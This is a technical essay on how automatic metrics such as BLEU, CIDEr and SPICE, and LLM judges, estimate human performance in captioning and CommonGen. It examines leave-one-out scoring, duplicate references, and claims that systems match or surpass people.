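CIDEr-D has a maximum of 10, so 37.64 can't be a raw score. If CommonGen followed the common practice of multiplying by 100, T5-Large's listed 15.13 would be a raw score of only 0.15. Repeating "A man is playing" for every video in MSVD gets the same score. A model that uses about 95% of the required words should do far better, because those words have high rarity weights.

Suppose a candidate's single-word vector has a cosine of 0.5 with each reference's, and none of its longer n-grams match. The cosines for the four n-gram lengths then average 0.125, so CIDEr-D is 1.25 before any length penalty. T5-Large's score is close to that if CommonGen multiplies CIDEr-D by 10, and far below it if the factor is 100. The factor is therefore almost certainly 10, which makes CommonGen's maximum score 100. On COCO's usual scale, T5-Large scores 1.51 and people score 3.76.

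### What one more reference changed

An earlier version of the CommonGen paper gave quite different human scores. Its test set had 6,042 sentences for 1,497 concept-sets, or about four each. Lin and colleagues later added one reference per test item and left the concept-sets unchanged. They kept an older leaderboard with system scores on the four-reference version, so readers can compare how the added reference affected human scores and T5-Large's scores.

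| Metric | People, before | People, after | T5-Large, before | T5-Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 44.90 | 46.49 | 28.60 | 31.96 |
| CIDEr | 43.53 | 37.64 | 14.96 | 15.13 |
| SPICE | 63.50 | 52.43 | 31.60 | 28.86 |

Each held-out human sentence went from about three references to four, while T5-Large went from four to five.

BLEU should rise with another reference, because every candidate then has more n-grams to match. But the human score rose surprisingly little, by 1.59 points compared with 3.36 for T5-Large. An extra reference normally helps less when a candidate already has more of them, so the human score, which is computed against fewer references, should have risen more than T5-Large's.

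SPICE's formula explains why both scores fell. A new reference usually adds claims to the merged graph that the candidate doesn't make. Let the candidate have *a* tuples and the merged graph *b*, with *k* matches between them. If the new reference adds *n* tuples to the graph and *q* of those match the candidate, the score changes from

$$F = \frac{2k}{a+b} \qquad\text{to}\qquad F' = \frac{2(k+q)}{a+b+n}$$

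The score falls whenever *q*/*n* is less than *F*/2. A sentence with a SPICE score of 0.635 therefore scores lower unless it matches about 32% of the new tuples, while one with a score of 0.316 needs to match only 16%. We would therefore expect a larger fall for people than for T5-Large. We can't tell from the formula whether the human score should have fallen by 17%, because that depends on what the new references contain.

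The drop in CIDEr is the hardest to explain. For *m* references to one input, the leave-one-out CIDEr score is the average similarity over all ordered pairs:

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j\neq i} s(r_i, r_j)$$

If the added sentences are like the old ones, this average should stay about the same however large *m* is. Chan and colleagues nevertheless found that human CIDEr scores fell as they used more references, while scores on the other metrics rose. They attribute the drop to the rarity weights. With more references, each n-gram appears in the references for more inputs, so its weight goes down. But the same weights apply to systems, and T5-Large's CIDEr score rose slightly.

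The new references themselves are a more likely cause. Four references make 12 ordered pairs and five make 20, so adding a fifth creates eight new pairs. For the average to fall from 43.53 to 37.64, those eight pairs must average about 28.8, a third less than the old pairs. By the same arithmetic, T5-Large's output has a similarity of 15.8 to the new references, slightly higher than its 14.96 to the old ones. The new references therefore seem to be at least as close to model output as the old ones, but much less similar to the old ones than the old ones are to each other. This would also explain why the human BLEU score rose so little.

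The newer references narrowed the measured gap between models and people from 32.9 SPICE points to 23.6, although no model had improved. The earlier abstract reported 30.6 for T5 and 63.5 for people. According to the CommonGen repository, the preprint may contain outdated statistics, so a paper that still quotes 63.5 should be read with care.

Even the current gap comes from scoring people against about four references and systems against about five. A rough correction using T5-Large's scores on the older, four-reference set puts people 17.9 points ahead in BLEU-4 instead of 14.5, and 20.8 points ahead in SPICE instead of 23.6. The mismatch therefore favours systems on BLEU-4 and people on SPICE.

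### Near-duplicates

For *hand*, *hold*, *walk* and *water*, Lin and colleagues print these three references:

- The couple holds hands as they walk by the water.
- The girl is walking holding in her hand a bottle of water.
- The couple hold hands while they walk by the water.

The two references about the couple differ in only two words. Each has a bigram precision of 5/9 against the other references, and the sentence about the girl has 0/11, so the mean is 0.37. If either sentence about the couple were missing, the remaining two references would share no bigrams and the mean would be zero. One near-duplicate is enough to raise this item's mean above that of the item about washing hands, even though each sentence here is compared with only two references instead of four.

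Duplicates also affect human estimates for whole datasets. The table gives results from Chan and colleagues for COCO and three sets of short videos.

| Dataset | References per item | Captions that aren't exact repeats | Human BLEU-4 | Human CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5 | 99.9% | 0.152 | 0.79 |
| VATEX | 10 | 100% | 0.234 | 0.61 |
| MSR-VTT | 20 | 92.7% | 0.209 | 0.43 |
| MSVD | 36–41 | 85.3% | 0.453 | 1.04 |

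MSVD's human BLEU is three times COCO's, but this doesn't show that its workers wrote better captions. They wrote many more for each video, and about 15% were repeats. Chan and colleagues also found that human BLEU fell as the references for an item became more varied in meaning. The number of references doesn't determine the score on its own, since MSR-VTT has twice as many as VATEX but a lower BLEU score.

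Near-duplicates may also help explain why CommonGen's human score is so high. Its BLEU-4 of 46.49 is more than twice COCO's 19.5, although both use about four references and COCO's captions at least describe the same photograph. The published CommonGen examples don't suggest so much overlap. In the references for five concept-sets (those about washing hands, walking by water, massage, lassoing cows and cleaning windows), only 8 of 159 4-grams occur in another reference for the same item.

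If those examples are typical, a BLEU-4 of 46 is impossible. Either the full test set contains many more near-copies than the examples do, or the calculation differed from the description. Mistakenly leaving each sentence among its own references would inflate CIDEr and make it fall when a reference was added, as it did, but it would also have made BLEU 100. Counting repeated and nearly repeated sentences in the test set would be a good first check.

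### Who writes the references, and under what instructions

A leave-one-out score averages over everyone who wrote the references, so careless work counts as human performance. CommonGen's ungrammatical reference about cleaning a window has a bigram precision of 5/11 against the two other references printed with it, the same as the best of the five sentences about washing hands. Another reference, "When those men ride a horse for the first time and lasso those cows", isn't a complete sentence. One worker wrote "I can read and write English" in the note on commonsense facts for a sentence about a cowboy.

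Good writing can score badly too. In MSR-VTT, about 20 people described a video of someone stirring potato salad. One accurate caption, "Someone mixes a potato salad," has a BLEU score of almost zero against the others, while another accurate one, "the bowl of potato salad is stirred," scores 0.33. Averaging over thousands of sentences hides this variation but doesn't make the individual scores more meaningful.

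For each *SummEval* article, Casola and colleagues scored every human summary against the others and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest scores. On ROUGE-1 the gap averaged about 35 points out of 100, compared with less than 20 for the systems' summaries of the same article. They caution that the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because each human summary was scored against a slightly different set of references. Still, the human range was much wider, even though there were more systems than human writers.

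Instructions to writers can make human scores vary less without raising the average. GUMSum is a collection of summaries in 12 genres, written under detailed guidelines. Casola and colleagues found that its references resemble each other more than *SummEval*'s do, and suggest that the guidelines are the reason. Its human ROUGE-L scores had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 5, but the averages were almost equal, at 27.5 and 28.5. Writers for DUC2004, a set of news summaries of at most 75 characters, could choose between a short sentence and a list of keywords. Its average was lower, at 24.9, perhaps because a sentence and a keyword list share few word sequences even when they report the same news.

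## Why systems can outscore the human estimate

A leave-one-out score measures how closely a randomly chosen person's text resembles other people's. A system can instead produce the most typical text every time, and a metric that rewards similarity to the references will then usually score it above the human average, even if readers would prefer the human texts.

### The typical text against the average one

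Suppose that people given a certain input write text *a* with probability $p(a)$, and let $s(a,b)$ be the metric's score for candidate *a* against a single reference *b*. If the metric averages over references, the expected score for always giving text *a* is

$$f(a)=\sum_b p(b)\,s(a,b)$$

A held-out human text is itself a random draw, so the expected leave-one-out score is the average of *f* over the texts people write:

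$$H=\sum_a p(a)\,f(a)\;\le\;\max_a f(a)$$

The inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. A system that always produced the highest-scoring human text would therefore have an expected score of at least *H*, and strictly more than *H* unless *f* is the same for every text people write. This is true for any number of references. A text that nobody wrote may score even higher.

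For example, suppose people write three sentences, A, B and C, equally often. The similarity score is 1 for an exact match, 0.6 between A and either of the others, and 0.2 between B and C.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Independent human writers average 0.64, while a system that always answers A scores 0.73. A needn't be the best of the three sentences. B and C might be more vivid but have little in common because each includes a different detail.

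Some metrics don't average over references. METEOR, as Caglayan and colleagues note, uses the score for the best-matching reference. Under such a metric, *H* is still an average over candidates, so some fixed answer does at least as well as the average person. That answer may not be the text with the highest average similarity, and its lead may be small. With two random references in the example, always answering A scores 0.82 and people average 0.79. With four references, both figures round to 0.92 because most answers exactly match one of them.

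BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so individual inputs have no scores of their own to average. The argument therefore applies only to complete sets of answers. At least one set matches or exceeds the expected human score, but it need not consist of the most typical text for each input. CIDEr fits the argument better because it averages over references, but its rarity weights depend on the references for other inputs.

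The proof also assumes that people write independently. If one worker submits two near-copies for the same input, each matches the other when it is held out, though no system could have predicted that wording. The leave-one-out score can then exceed what any fixed answer would get.

### How systems arrive at typical text

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. If those probabilities exactly matched the human distribution and a program sampled words from them, its expected score would be *H*. Instead of sampling, captioning and translation programs usually use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, or beam search, which looks for a probable whole sentence. Both tend to produce common wording.

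The most probable text isn't always the most typical in the sense of the proof. If people wrote B 40% of the time and A and C 30% each, B would be the most probable answer but would score 0.64, the same as the human average, while A would score 0.72. Training with CIDEr as the reward optimizes for typicality more directly, because a caption's reward is its average similarity to the references, which estimates *f*.

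Chan and colleagues suggest that captioning models learn to imitate a uniform subset of the human captions and ignore the rest. They point out that two teams raised their models' scores on n-gram metrics by training on fewer captions per video. They also calculated how few training captions a program would need to match the best system's BLEU if it could always choose the best one for each validation video. It needed only 43 captions for MSVD and 156 for MSR-VTT. The program used the reference captions to choose, which a real system can't do, but the result shows that a small set of general sentences can score well.

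One of their MSR-VTT examples is a video of a woman presenting a noodle dish. The human captions have an average BLEU of 0.40 against each other. Some mention details such as prawns, broth and decorated chopsticks, but the highest-scoring caption, at 0.98, is the plain "a woman describing a noodle dish in a white bowl". A captioning system produced "there is a man is talking about a dish", which is ungrammatical and gets the speaker's sex wrong, but scores 0.47, above the human average.

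### Human and system scores on the same references

Caglayan and colleagues tested whether such results extend to whole datasets. They computed leave-one-out scores for people and scored each system against the same number of references. The systems were Google Translate for 1,357 Chinese sentences and a strong 2018 captioning model for 5,000 COCO images. For 3,000 VATEX videos, which have captions in English and Chinese, they trained simpler models. Each cell gives the human score and then the system's.

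| Test set | BLEU | METEOR | CIDEr | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 38.2 / 41.8 | 33.1 / 32.6 | 2.20 / 2.13 | 59.5 / 59.5 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| COCO | 19.5 / 30.3 | 24.2 / 25.1 | 0.88 / 1.05 | 46.7 / 53.0 | 0.55 / 0.61 |
| VATEX, English | 24.1 / 30.6 | 24.9 / 23.0 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 48.8 / 51.4 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
| VATEX, Chinese | 17.3 / 25.3 | 22.1 / 24.5 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 45.8 / 50.8 | 0.56 / 0.59 |

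The system scores higher in 14 of the 20 comparisons, people score higher in five, and one is a tie. The system has the higher BLEU score on every test set, with a lead of almost 11 points on COCO. People lead on METEOR and CIDEr for translation and for the English video captions, and by 0.01 on BERTScore for translation. The translation differences on METEOR and CIDEr are smaller than the spread between the four human translations.

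The VATEX exception seems to be real, because Chan and colleagues also found it with a different system. People again scored higher than the system on METEOR and CIDEr and lower on BLEU and ROUGE-L. VATEX's English captions are longer than those in the other three datasets they studied and have about two verbs each, so a system has more details to get wrong. These videos also have a typical caption, but a system has to recognize what happens in the video to produce it. On COCO, by contrast, the best captioning model scored 0.41 in BLEU and 1.41 in CIDEr, well above the human estimates of 0.15 and 0.79, although the model may have had the advantage of being scored against one extra reference.

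Neither study had people read the captions. A good system could in principle describe photographs better than hurried crowd workers do, but Caglayan and colleagues assumed that human text should score higher because it serves as the standard.

### What readers thought of the captions

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) collected the missing ratings in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*. They took 500 COCO test images, each with one human caption and captions from four models, and shuffled the captions so raters didn't know the source of each. Raters gave up to five points for precision (whether the caption was accurate) and five for recall (whether it covered what mattered in the picture). The total score is the average of the two, minus small penalties for faults such as bad grammar. Automatic metrics that need references compared every candidate with the same four human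 captions.

| Writer | Precision | Recall | Total | BLEU | SPICE | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 26.2 | 23.7 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 31.6 | 24.3 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 28.4 | 21.0 | 110.7 |

The raters ranked human captions clearly first, but those captions had the lowest BLEU score and were level on CIDEr with Up-Down, the model the raters liked least. On COCO's public leaderboard, which ranks entries by CIDEr with 40 references per image, human captions placed 250th.

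People's largest advantage was in recall, and the examples suggest this is because a typical caption leaves out whatever makes the picture unusual, which is often what a reader most needs to know. One photograph shows a broken fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow. The caption "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street" has a CIDEr score of 205, while the human caption, which mentions the rainbow, has 121. For another photograph, three models wrote that a man was holding a racket on a tennis court, while the person wrote that the player "shows controlled excitement while a crowd watches".

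The raters were four of the paper's authors, who could probably recognise some human captions by their odd details and slips. A second rater checked the first one's marks rather than scoring independently, so the high agreement between them (a kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall) may be inflated. The 0.31 gap between people and the best model is still several times the margin of error. However, the models tested date from 2021 or earlier, and current ones may well write better captions than COCO's crowd workers did.

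CLIPScore, which needs no references, did rank the human captions first, but only by 0.791 to 0.784. Adding the human captions to the test lowered every other metric's correlation with the ratings of individual captions. CIDEr's correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.23, and BLEU's fell from 0.25 to 0.13.

### Measuring the bias towards machine text

A metric could score a system above people because the system really is better. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, separated this possibility from bias by comparing human and machine texts with equal ratings. They modelled metric *j*'s score for writer *i* on example *k* as

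$$s_{ijk}=\beta_0^j\,\mathbf{1}[i\text{ is a machine}]+\beta_1^j\,h_{ik}+\gamma_k+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $h_{ik}$ is the expert rating of the text, $\gamma_k$ adjusts for how hard each example is, and ε is random noise. The coefficient $\beta_0$ is the extra score a machine's text gets over an equally well-rated human text. It is measured in standard deviations of the metric, so results for different metrics are comparable.

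| Metric | Chinese–English | English–German | News summaries | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.64 | – | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| CIDEr | – | – | – | 0.43 |
| SPICE | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.45 |
| COMET | 0.27 | 0.08 | −0.17 | – |
| COMET-QE | 0.13 | −0.17 | 0.02 | – |
| CLIPScore | – | – | – | −0.04 |

COMET is a neural translation metric, and COMET-QE is a version that doesn't use references. Most coefficients are positive, and those for BLEU and ROUGE-L are among the larger in every task. The summaries are a poor test because the "human" texts were news-site highlights strung together. The size of the effect also depends on the translator. When the researchers swapped the two human translations, making the former reference the candidate, BLEU's coefficient for Chinese to English fell from 0.62 to 0.30.

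Kasai and colleagues suggest that people write more varied text than machines do, so good human texts often differ from the references. This agrees with the argument about typical text and with the small coefficients for COMET-QE and CLIPScore, which don't use references. But dropping the references isn't enough to remove the bias. The largest coefficients in the study, 1.13 and 1.46, belong to Prism-src, which doesn't use references either. It scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns it, which probably favours the predictable wording that translation systems produce.

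Training on the metric is a simpler explanation for some of the captioning result. According to an appendix to the 2022 paper, its versions of the two VinVL models had been trained to maximise CIDEr. But Up-Down had not, and it still outscored people on BLEU and ROUGE-L, so this training can't be the whole explanation.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In October 2020, Microsoft's *Azure Cognitive Services has achieved human parity in image captioning* announced a system whose captions were in many cases more accurate than people's, "as measured by the NOCAPS benchmark". In a longer article, Microsoft called the captions "more descriptive and accurate" than those people had written for the same images. The title of Microsoft's *Novel object captioning surpasses human performance on benchmarks* claims more than parity.

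Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) built *nocaps* to test whether a system can describe objects that its training captions rarely or never mention. For each of 15,100 photographs, they collected 11 captions, picked one at random to represent human performance, and used the other ten as references for scoring both people and systems. They also showed the caption writers the names of objects in the picture, because in a pilot someone had described a red panda as a brown rodent. At the time they believed *nocaps* was the only captioning benchmark on which people still beat the best models on automatic metrics.

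*VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2020) describes the system behind Microsoft's claim. The system learned object names from 1.7 million labelled images and caption structure from COCO.

| Objects in the image | CIDEr, system | CIDEr, people | SPICE, system | SPICE, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 89.0 | 80.6 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Familiar and new | 87.8 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| New only | 80.1 | 91.6 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
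| All images | 86.6 | 85.3 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The claim rests on the 1.3-point lead in CIDEr over all images. People score higher in every group on SPICE, which comes closer to measuring accuracy and detail. They also lead by 11.5 CIDEr points on images with only new objects, and the benchmark was designed to test the ability to describe such objects. Knowing the objects' names may have helped people on those images.

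The lead also seems to depend on how the researchers tuned the system. On the validation images, people scored 87.1 in CIDEr. The system scored 85.3 before self-critical sequence training, which usually uses CIDEr as its reward, and 88.3 afterwards. Its SPICE score rose only from 12.2 to 12.4. The winning version also used constrained beam search, which looks for a probable caption that includes the objects a detector has found.

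Hu and colleagues accurately state in their abstract that the system surpassed the human CIDEr score. Supporting Microsoft's broader statements would require people to compare the captions, but the paper compares the system with people only on CIDEr and SPICE. The system was a real advance, scoring 87.5 on validation images with only new objects, compared with 31.3 for an earlier model. But a narrow lead on a metric that rewards typical captions can't establish that its captions were more accurate than people's.

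### Superhuman scores in language understanding

Claims like this are common outside text generation too. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined benchmarks in which a system answers questions or classifies sentences. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tasks, the best systems beat the human figures on six. But for most tasks, the human figures came from only part of the test set, in one case 3%, while the systems' scores came from all of it. Pay for one task was $3.60 an hour, and some of the official answers were wrong.

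Declerck and colleagues' point about SQuAD, a reading test, also applies to leave-one-out scores. The first version of SQuAD estimated human performance by scoring one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, which they think probably underestimates people. The second version used a majority vote, which selects the most typical human answer and so gives people an advantage that systems already have. Free text can't be put to a vote like this, but researchers could collect two sets of human texts per input, take the text in one set that is most similar to the rest of that set, and score it against the other set. In the example with A, B and C, this method would almost always select A if the first set were large enough, raising the human score from 0.64 to 0.73.

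Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither supports claims of superhuman ability nor shows that people are still better. They discuss text generation only briefly, though having no single right answer makes the problem worse there.

### CommonGen, where people stayed ahead

On CommonGen the human estimate was higher than any system's score. The table gives selected entries from the leaderboard of the USC INK Lab.

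| Entry | Date | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 46.49 | 37.64 | 52.43 |
| DKMR² | June 2022 | 44.33 | 19.54 | 34.59 |
| KFCNet | June 2021 | 43.62 | 18.85 | 33.91 |
| RE-T5 | January 2021 | 40.86 | 17.66 | 31.08 |
| T5-Large | June 2020 | 31.96 | 15.13 | 28.86 |
| T5-Base | June 2020 | 18.55 | 9.40 | 19.87 |

DKMR², the best entry, nearly reached the human BLEU score but got only two thirds of the human SPICE and about half of the human CIDEr. Part of its BLEU score comes from being compared with five references, while people were compared with four. If its BLEU fell as much as T5-Large's did with four references, it would score about 41. The leaderboard has at least one error, since an October 2022 entry based on T5-Base has exactly the same three scores as T5-Large.

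The proof shows only that a sufficiently typical answer exists, so these results don't contradict it. If the references are independent, some sentence for each concept-set would match or beat the human average. Either the systems failed to find such sentences or the references aren't independent.

The openness of CommonGen's task can't by itself put people ahead of systems. The words *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw* fit many scenes, so people's sentences also differ from each other. Suppose people choose equally among ten scenes, and two sentences score 1 if they share a scene and 0 otherwise. People then average 0.1, and so does a system that always describes the same one of those scenes. Openness can therefore remove a system's advantage, but it should also make the human scores low, and they are high. CommonGen's human SPICE is more than twice the 23.7 that Kasai and colleagues found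 for people on COCO, while its best system is only about a third above COCO's best.

Weak systems are a better explanation, at least in part. T5-Large scored nine SPICE points more than the smaller T5-Base, so ability clearly mattered. On *nocaps*, too, people led by a wide margin until systems learned the objects' names. CommonGen's systems were also at a disadvantage because they learned from image and video captions, which may differ from the sentences crowd workers wrote specially as test references. However, progress had slowed by 2022. The best SPICE score rose by about five points in the leaderboard's first year and by less than one in the second, when it was still almost 18 points below the human estimate.

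Near-copies among the references would explain the high human scores. If exact copies accounted for the whole CIDEr gap, and other pairs of references were no more alike than the best system's sentences are to the references, more than a fifth of all reference pairs would have to be identical. The published examples don't show duplication on that scale.

The fifth references, added later, allow a rough estimate of this effect. Their average CIDEr similarity to the original four was about 28.8, compared with 43.5 among the four. If the later writers worked independently, 28.8 is the better estimate of how alike two people's sentences are. Unusual similarity among the original references would then explain only about half of the 18-point gap between people and the best system. Since some fixed sentence should score at least 28.8, the systems of 2022 were still well short of the typical human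 sentence.

The estimate is rough because the rarity weights changed too, and the near-copy explanation is still a hypothesis. A direct test would remove the near-copies, score each sentence only against sentences by other workers, and run a current model on the same references. The task's newer leaderboard is no substitute because it doesn't list SPICE or CIDEr.

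## Human limits measured by preference and agreement

CommonGen's newer leaderboard places people on the scale by having a judge compare each system's sentence directly with a human one, instead of using leave-one-out scores. Researchers who study metrics have also measured how well people predict each other's judgements. They assume that a metric's scores can't match human judgements more closely than those judgements match each other, but this isn't always true.

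### Human sentences as the opponent

CommonGen-Lite has 400 concept-sets and 900 human references. AI2 shows each model two worked examples and asks for a short, simple sentence. GPT-4 Turbo then compares the model's sentence with a human one and picks the one that describes the more natural and common scene, or declares a tie. AI2 instructs it to prefer the simpler and shorter sentence if both describe the same scene. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

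The USC INK Lab table has two rows for people, an "upper bound" of 100% and a "lower bound" of 50%. Both follow from the way the score works rather than from measurement. Human sentences would get 100% against themselves if the judge called every comparison a tie, and 50% against equally good sentences if the judge never called a tie.

Suppose a second group of people, as skilled as the first, wrote new sentences for the same concepts. If the judge declares a tie in a share *t* of the comparisons, each group wins half of the rest, so the new group scores

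$$W = \frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

If 10% of comparisons were ties, people would score 55%. AI2 could estimate the tie rate, *t*, by having the judge compare pairs of existing references. The 40 verdicts it prints are all wins or losses, which suggests that ties are rare and that people would score close to 50%.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 50.44%, the November version 50.78% and GPT-3.5 49.78%. With 900 comparisons, the margin of error is about three points, so the judge rated all three level with people. People did slightly better on the overall score, which also counts coverage and parts of speech. The human lower bound was 48.57, and the June version scored 45.11.

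*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defines human parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores people give to machine and human translations. If GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts replaced human scores, all three models would have reached parity on CommonGen-Lite. But this definition is easier to meet with less data. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a system that readers preferred only 40% of the time would usually reach parity.

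The judge's instructions also affect the result. For *car*, *drive*, *road* and *water*, the human sentence was "A man drives the car slowly because there is water on the road." The judge preferred GPT-3.5's sentence, "I drive my car on the road next to the water." But it preferred the human sentence to GPT-4's "The man drives his car on the road that runs alongside the sparkling water", which describes much the same scene as GPT-3.5's in three more words. Brevity doesn't explain every verdict, though, because another model's "The car drives on the road by the water" is shorter than GPT-3.5's and also lost to the human sentence.

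Because the judge looks for common scenes, this test shares some of the overlap metrics' bias towards typical text. A system that always describes the most ordinary scene could win more than half its comparisons with people, who sometimes write something unusual.

### GPT-4's low SPICE score

In *MORE*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 500 CommonGen items with the older metrics. Their own method, also called MORE, gives a small language model images and text from a web search.

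| Model | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 22.97 | 13.93 | 27.25 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 28.35 | 16.14 | 29.13 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 28.53 | 16.52 | 30.53 |
| GPT-4, no examples, limited length | 27.87 | 16.89 | 29.11 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 30.00 | 16.41 | 29.05 |
| MORE, 2.7 billion parameters | 32.53 | 17.30 | 32.81 |

GPT-4 was tested on the older version of the test set, which has about four references per item. On that version, T5-Large, a fine-tuned model from 2020, scored 31.60 for SPICE and people scored 63.50. GPT-4 scored slightly below T5-Large and less than half as high as people. On CommonGen-Lite, it was level with people.

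Both results can be true because a sentence's SPICE score falls when it includes sensible details that no reference mentions, while the judge only has to decide which sentence is better. If a sentence makes five claims, and three of them match three of the 12 claims in the merged reference graph, adding two such details lowers its SPICE score from 0.35 to 0.32, a larger drop than the gap between GPT-4 and MORE.

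Cui and colleagues observe that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually write long sentences, and they take this as a sign of missing commonsense knowledge. Length can't fully explain GPT-4's score, because limiting its sentences to the references' average length lowered SPICE further. The researchers found that the models left out more of the required concepts under this limit. Familiarity with the references' style probably matters too, since giving GPT-3.5 three examples raised its BLEU by more than five points.

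The printed outputs don't clearly favour either side. Given the words *drive*, *blower*, *side*, *blow* and *snow*, GPT-4 wrote "The snow blower will blow the snow to the side of the drive." The sentence is sensible, but it uses *drive* as a noun, which the references may not do. Given *decorate*, *music*, *background* and *tree*, it wrote about putting on music "to decorate the tree", which Cui and colleagues reasonably call nonsense.

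### Results for newer models

The CommonGen-Lite table stops at models from around the end of 2023 and includes none of the older fine-tuned systems. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* reports results for 11 open models released in 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of wins and ties for the six best of these models. CommonGen's training sentences are mostly human captions, while a language model wrote the sentences in CommonSyn, the paper's own training set.

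| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on CommonGen | Fine-tuned on CommonSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | 31.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9 | 32.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.2 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.7 | 28.7 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.2 | 35.9 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 53.6 |

Fine-tuning on human captions lowered the preference score of the three models that had done best without it. Across all 11 models, the preference score rose for five, fell for five and stayed the same for one. Because fine-tuning should make a model's wording more like the references and so raise its SPICE score, these results are further evidence that a sentence can resemble human captions without the judge preferring it.

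Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 27B scored lower than the 12B version, which is odd if the test measures ability. The paper describes the output of models without fine-tuning as often wordy. The model prompt printed in the paper doesn't ask for a short sentence, although the judge's instructions favour one. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may therefore come from learning the expected length.

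The best score, 53.6%, comes from a model with 27 billion parameters. Much stronger models exist now, so this score is weak evidence of how well the best current systems can do.

Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B won or tied against the human text 87.2% of the time when writing the last sentence of a short story, and 75.3% when explaining why a statement was implausible. The same model scored 19.0% on CommonGen. The quality of the human texts and the judge's instructions probably account for much of the difference, since it seems unlikely that the model writes stories so much better than people but simple sentences so much worse. The story result also shows that a system can score far above 50%, so 50% marks equality with particular human texts and isn't a ceiling.

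### How often the judge agrees with people

CommonSyn checked its GPT-4o judge by giving people the same instructions and 50 of the comparisons. On average, people agreed with GPT-4o 81.6% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.648. The small sample gives the agreement rate a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. Together, the agreement rate and kappa imply chance agreement of about 48%, as expected when two verdicts are about equally common and ties are very rare.

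An imperfect judge pulls scores towards 50%. If people prefer a system's sentence in a share *q* of comparisons and the judge reverses their verdict in a share *e*, the system scores

$$q' = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

With *e* at 18.4%, a system that people always preferred would score only 81.6%, so no system could reach the leaderboard's upper bound. Gemma's 53.6% would correspond to a true preference of about 56%. But the judge's error rate can't be the same for every pair, because Llama 3.2 1B scored 6.0% before fine-tuning and the formula can't produce a score below 18.4%. GPT-4o presumably makes fewer mistakes when one sentence is clearly worse.

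Some errors by LLM judges consistently favour one side. The known biases listed in the paper include a preference for long answers and for the judge's own output. GPT-4o is told to prefer concise sentences to limit the first bias, and only models from other developers are tested to limit the second. AI2's table is less protected against self-preference, because GPT-4 Turbo judged sentences by two other OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The best model from another developer scored only 39.44%. Self-preference may have contributed to the gap between that model and OpenAI's, but the table doesn't provide enough information to tell how much.

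The order of the texts can also matter. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, researchers asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences for the same concepts was more varied. It chose the second set 87.0% of the time, even though their order was random, so the researchers had to have it score each set from 1 to 5 instead.

Randomly swapping the order of the texts, as the CommonSyn researchers also did, prevents position bias from favouring models over people or the reverse, but the judgments remain noisy. If a judge automatically chose the second text in 74% of comparisons and judged the rest correctly, it would choose the second text 87% of the time, and a system that deserved to win every comparison would win only 63%. Judging variety is a different task from judging single sentences, and the 81.6% agreement with people suggests that GPT-4o's position bias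 is much weaker when it judges single sentences.

### How well people predict the consensus

Agreement among people can also set a human limit for the metrics themselves. Vedantam and colleagues measured it with the triplet test they had used to evaluate CIDEr. They split each image's 48 references in half. Workers' votes on the first 24 determined which of two captions was the consensus choice, and their votes on the second 24 served as the human prediction. The metrics also used the second 24 as their references.

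| Dataset | People | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-50S (photographs) | 90% | 82% |
| ABSTRACT-50S (clip-art scenes) | 83% | 82% |

The gap on photographs is real, because the test used 4,000 pairs of captions. The one-point gap on clip art comes from 400 pairs and is well within the margin of error. People probably agreed less on clip art because the scenes leave more to the imagination. For a picture of two children with balls, most of the captions shown in the paper say who has which ball, but one reads "Mike is sad that Jenny is leaving in five days."

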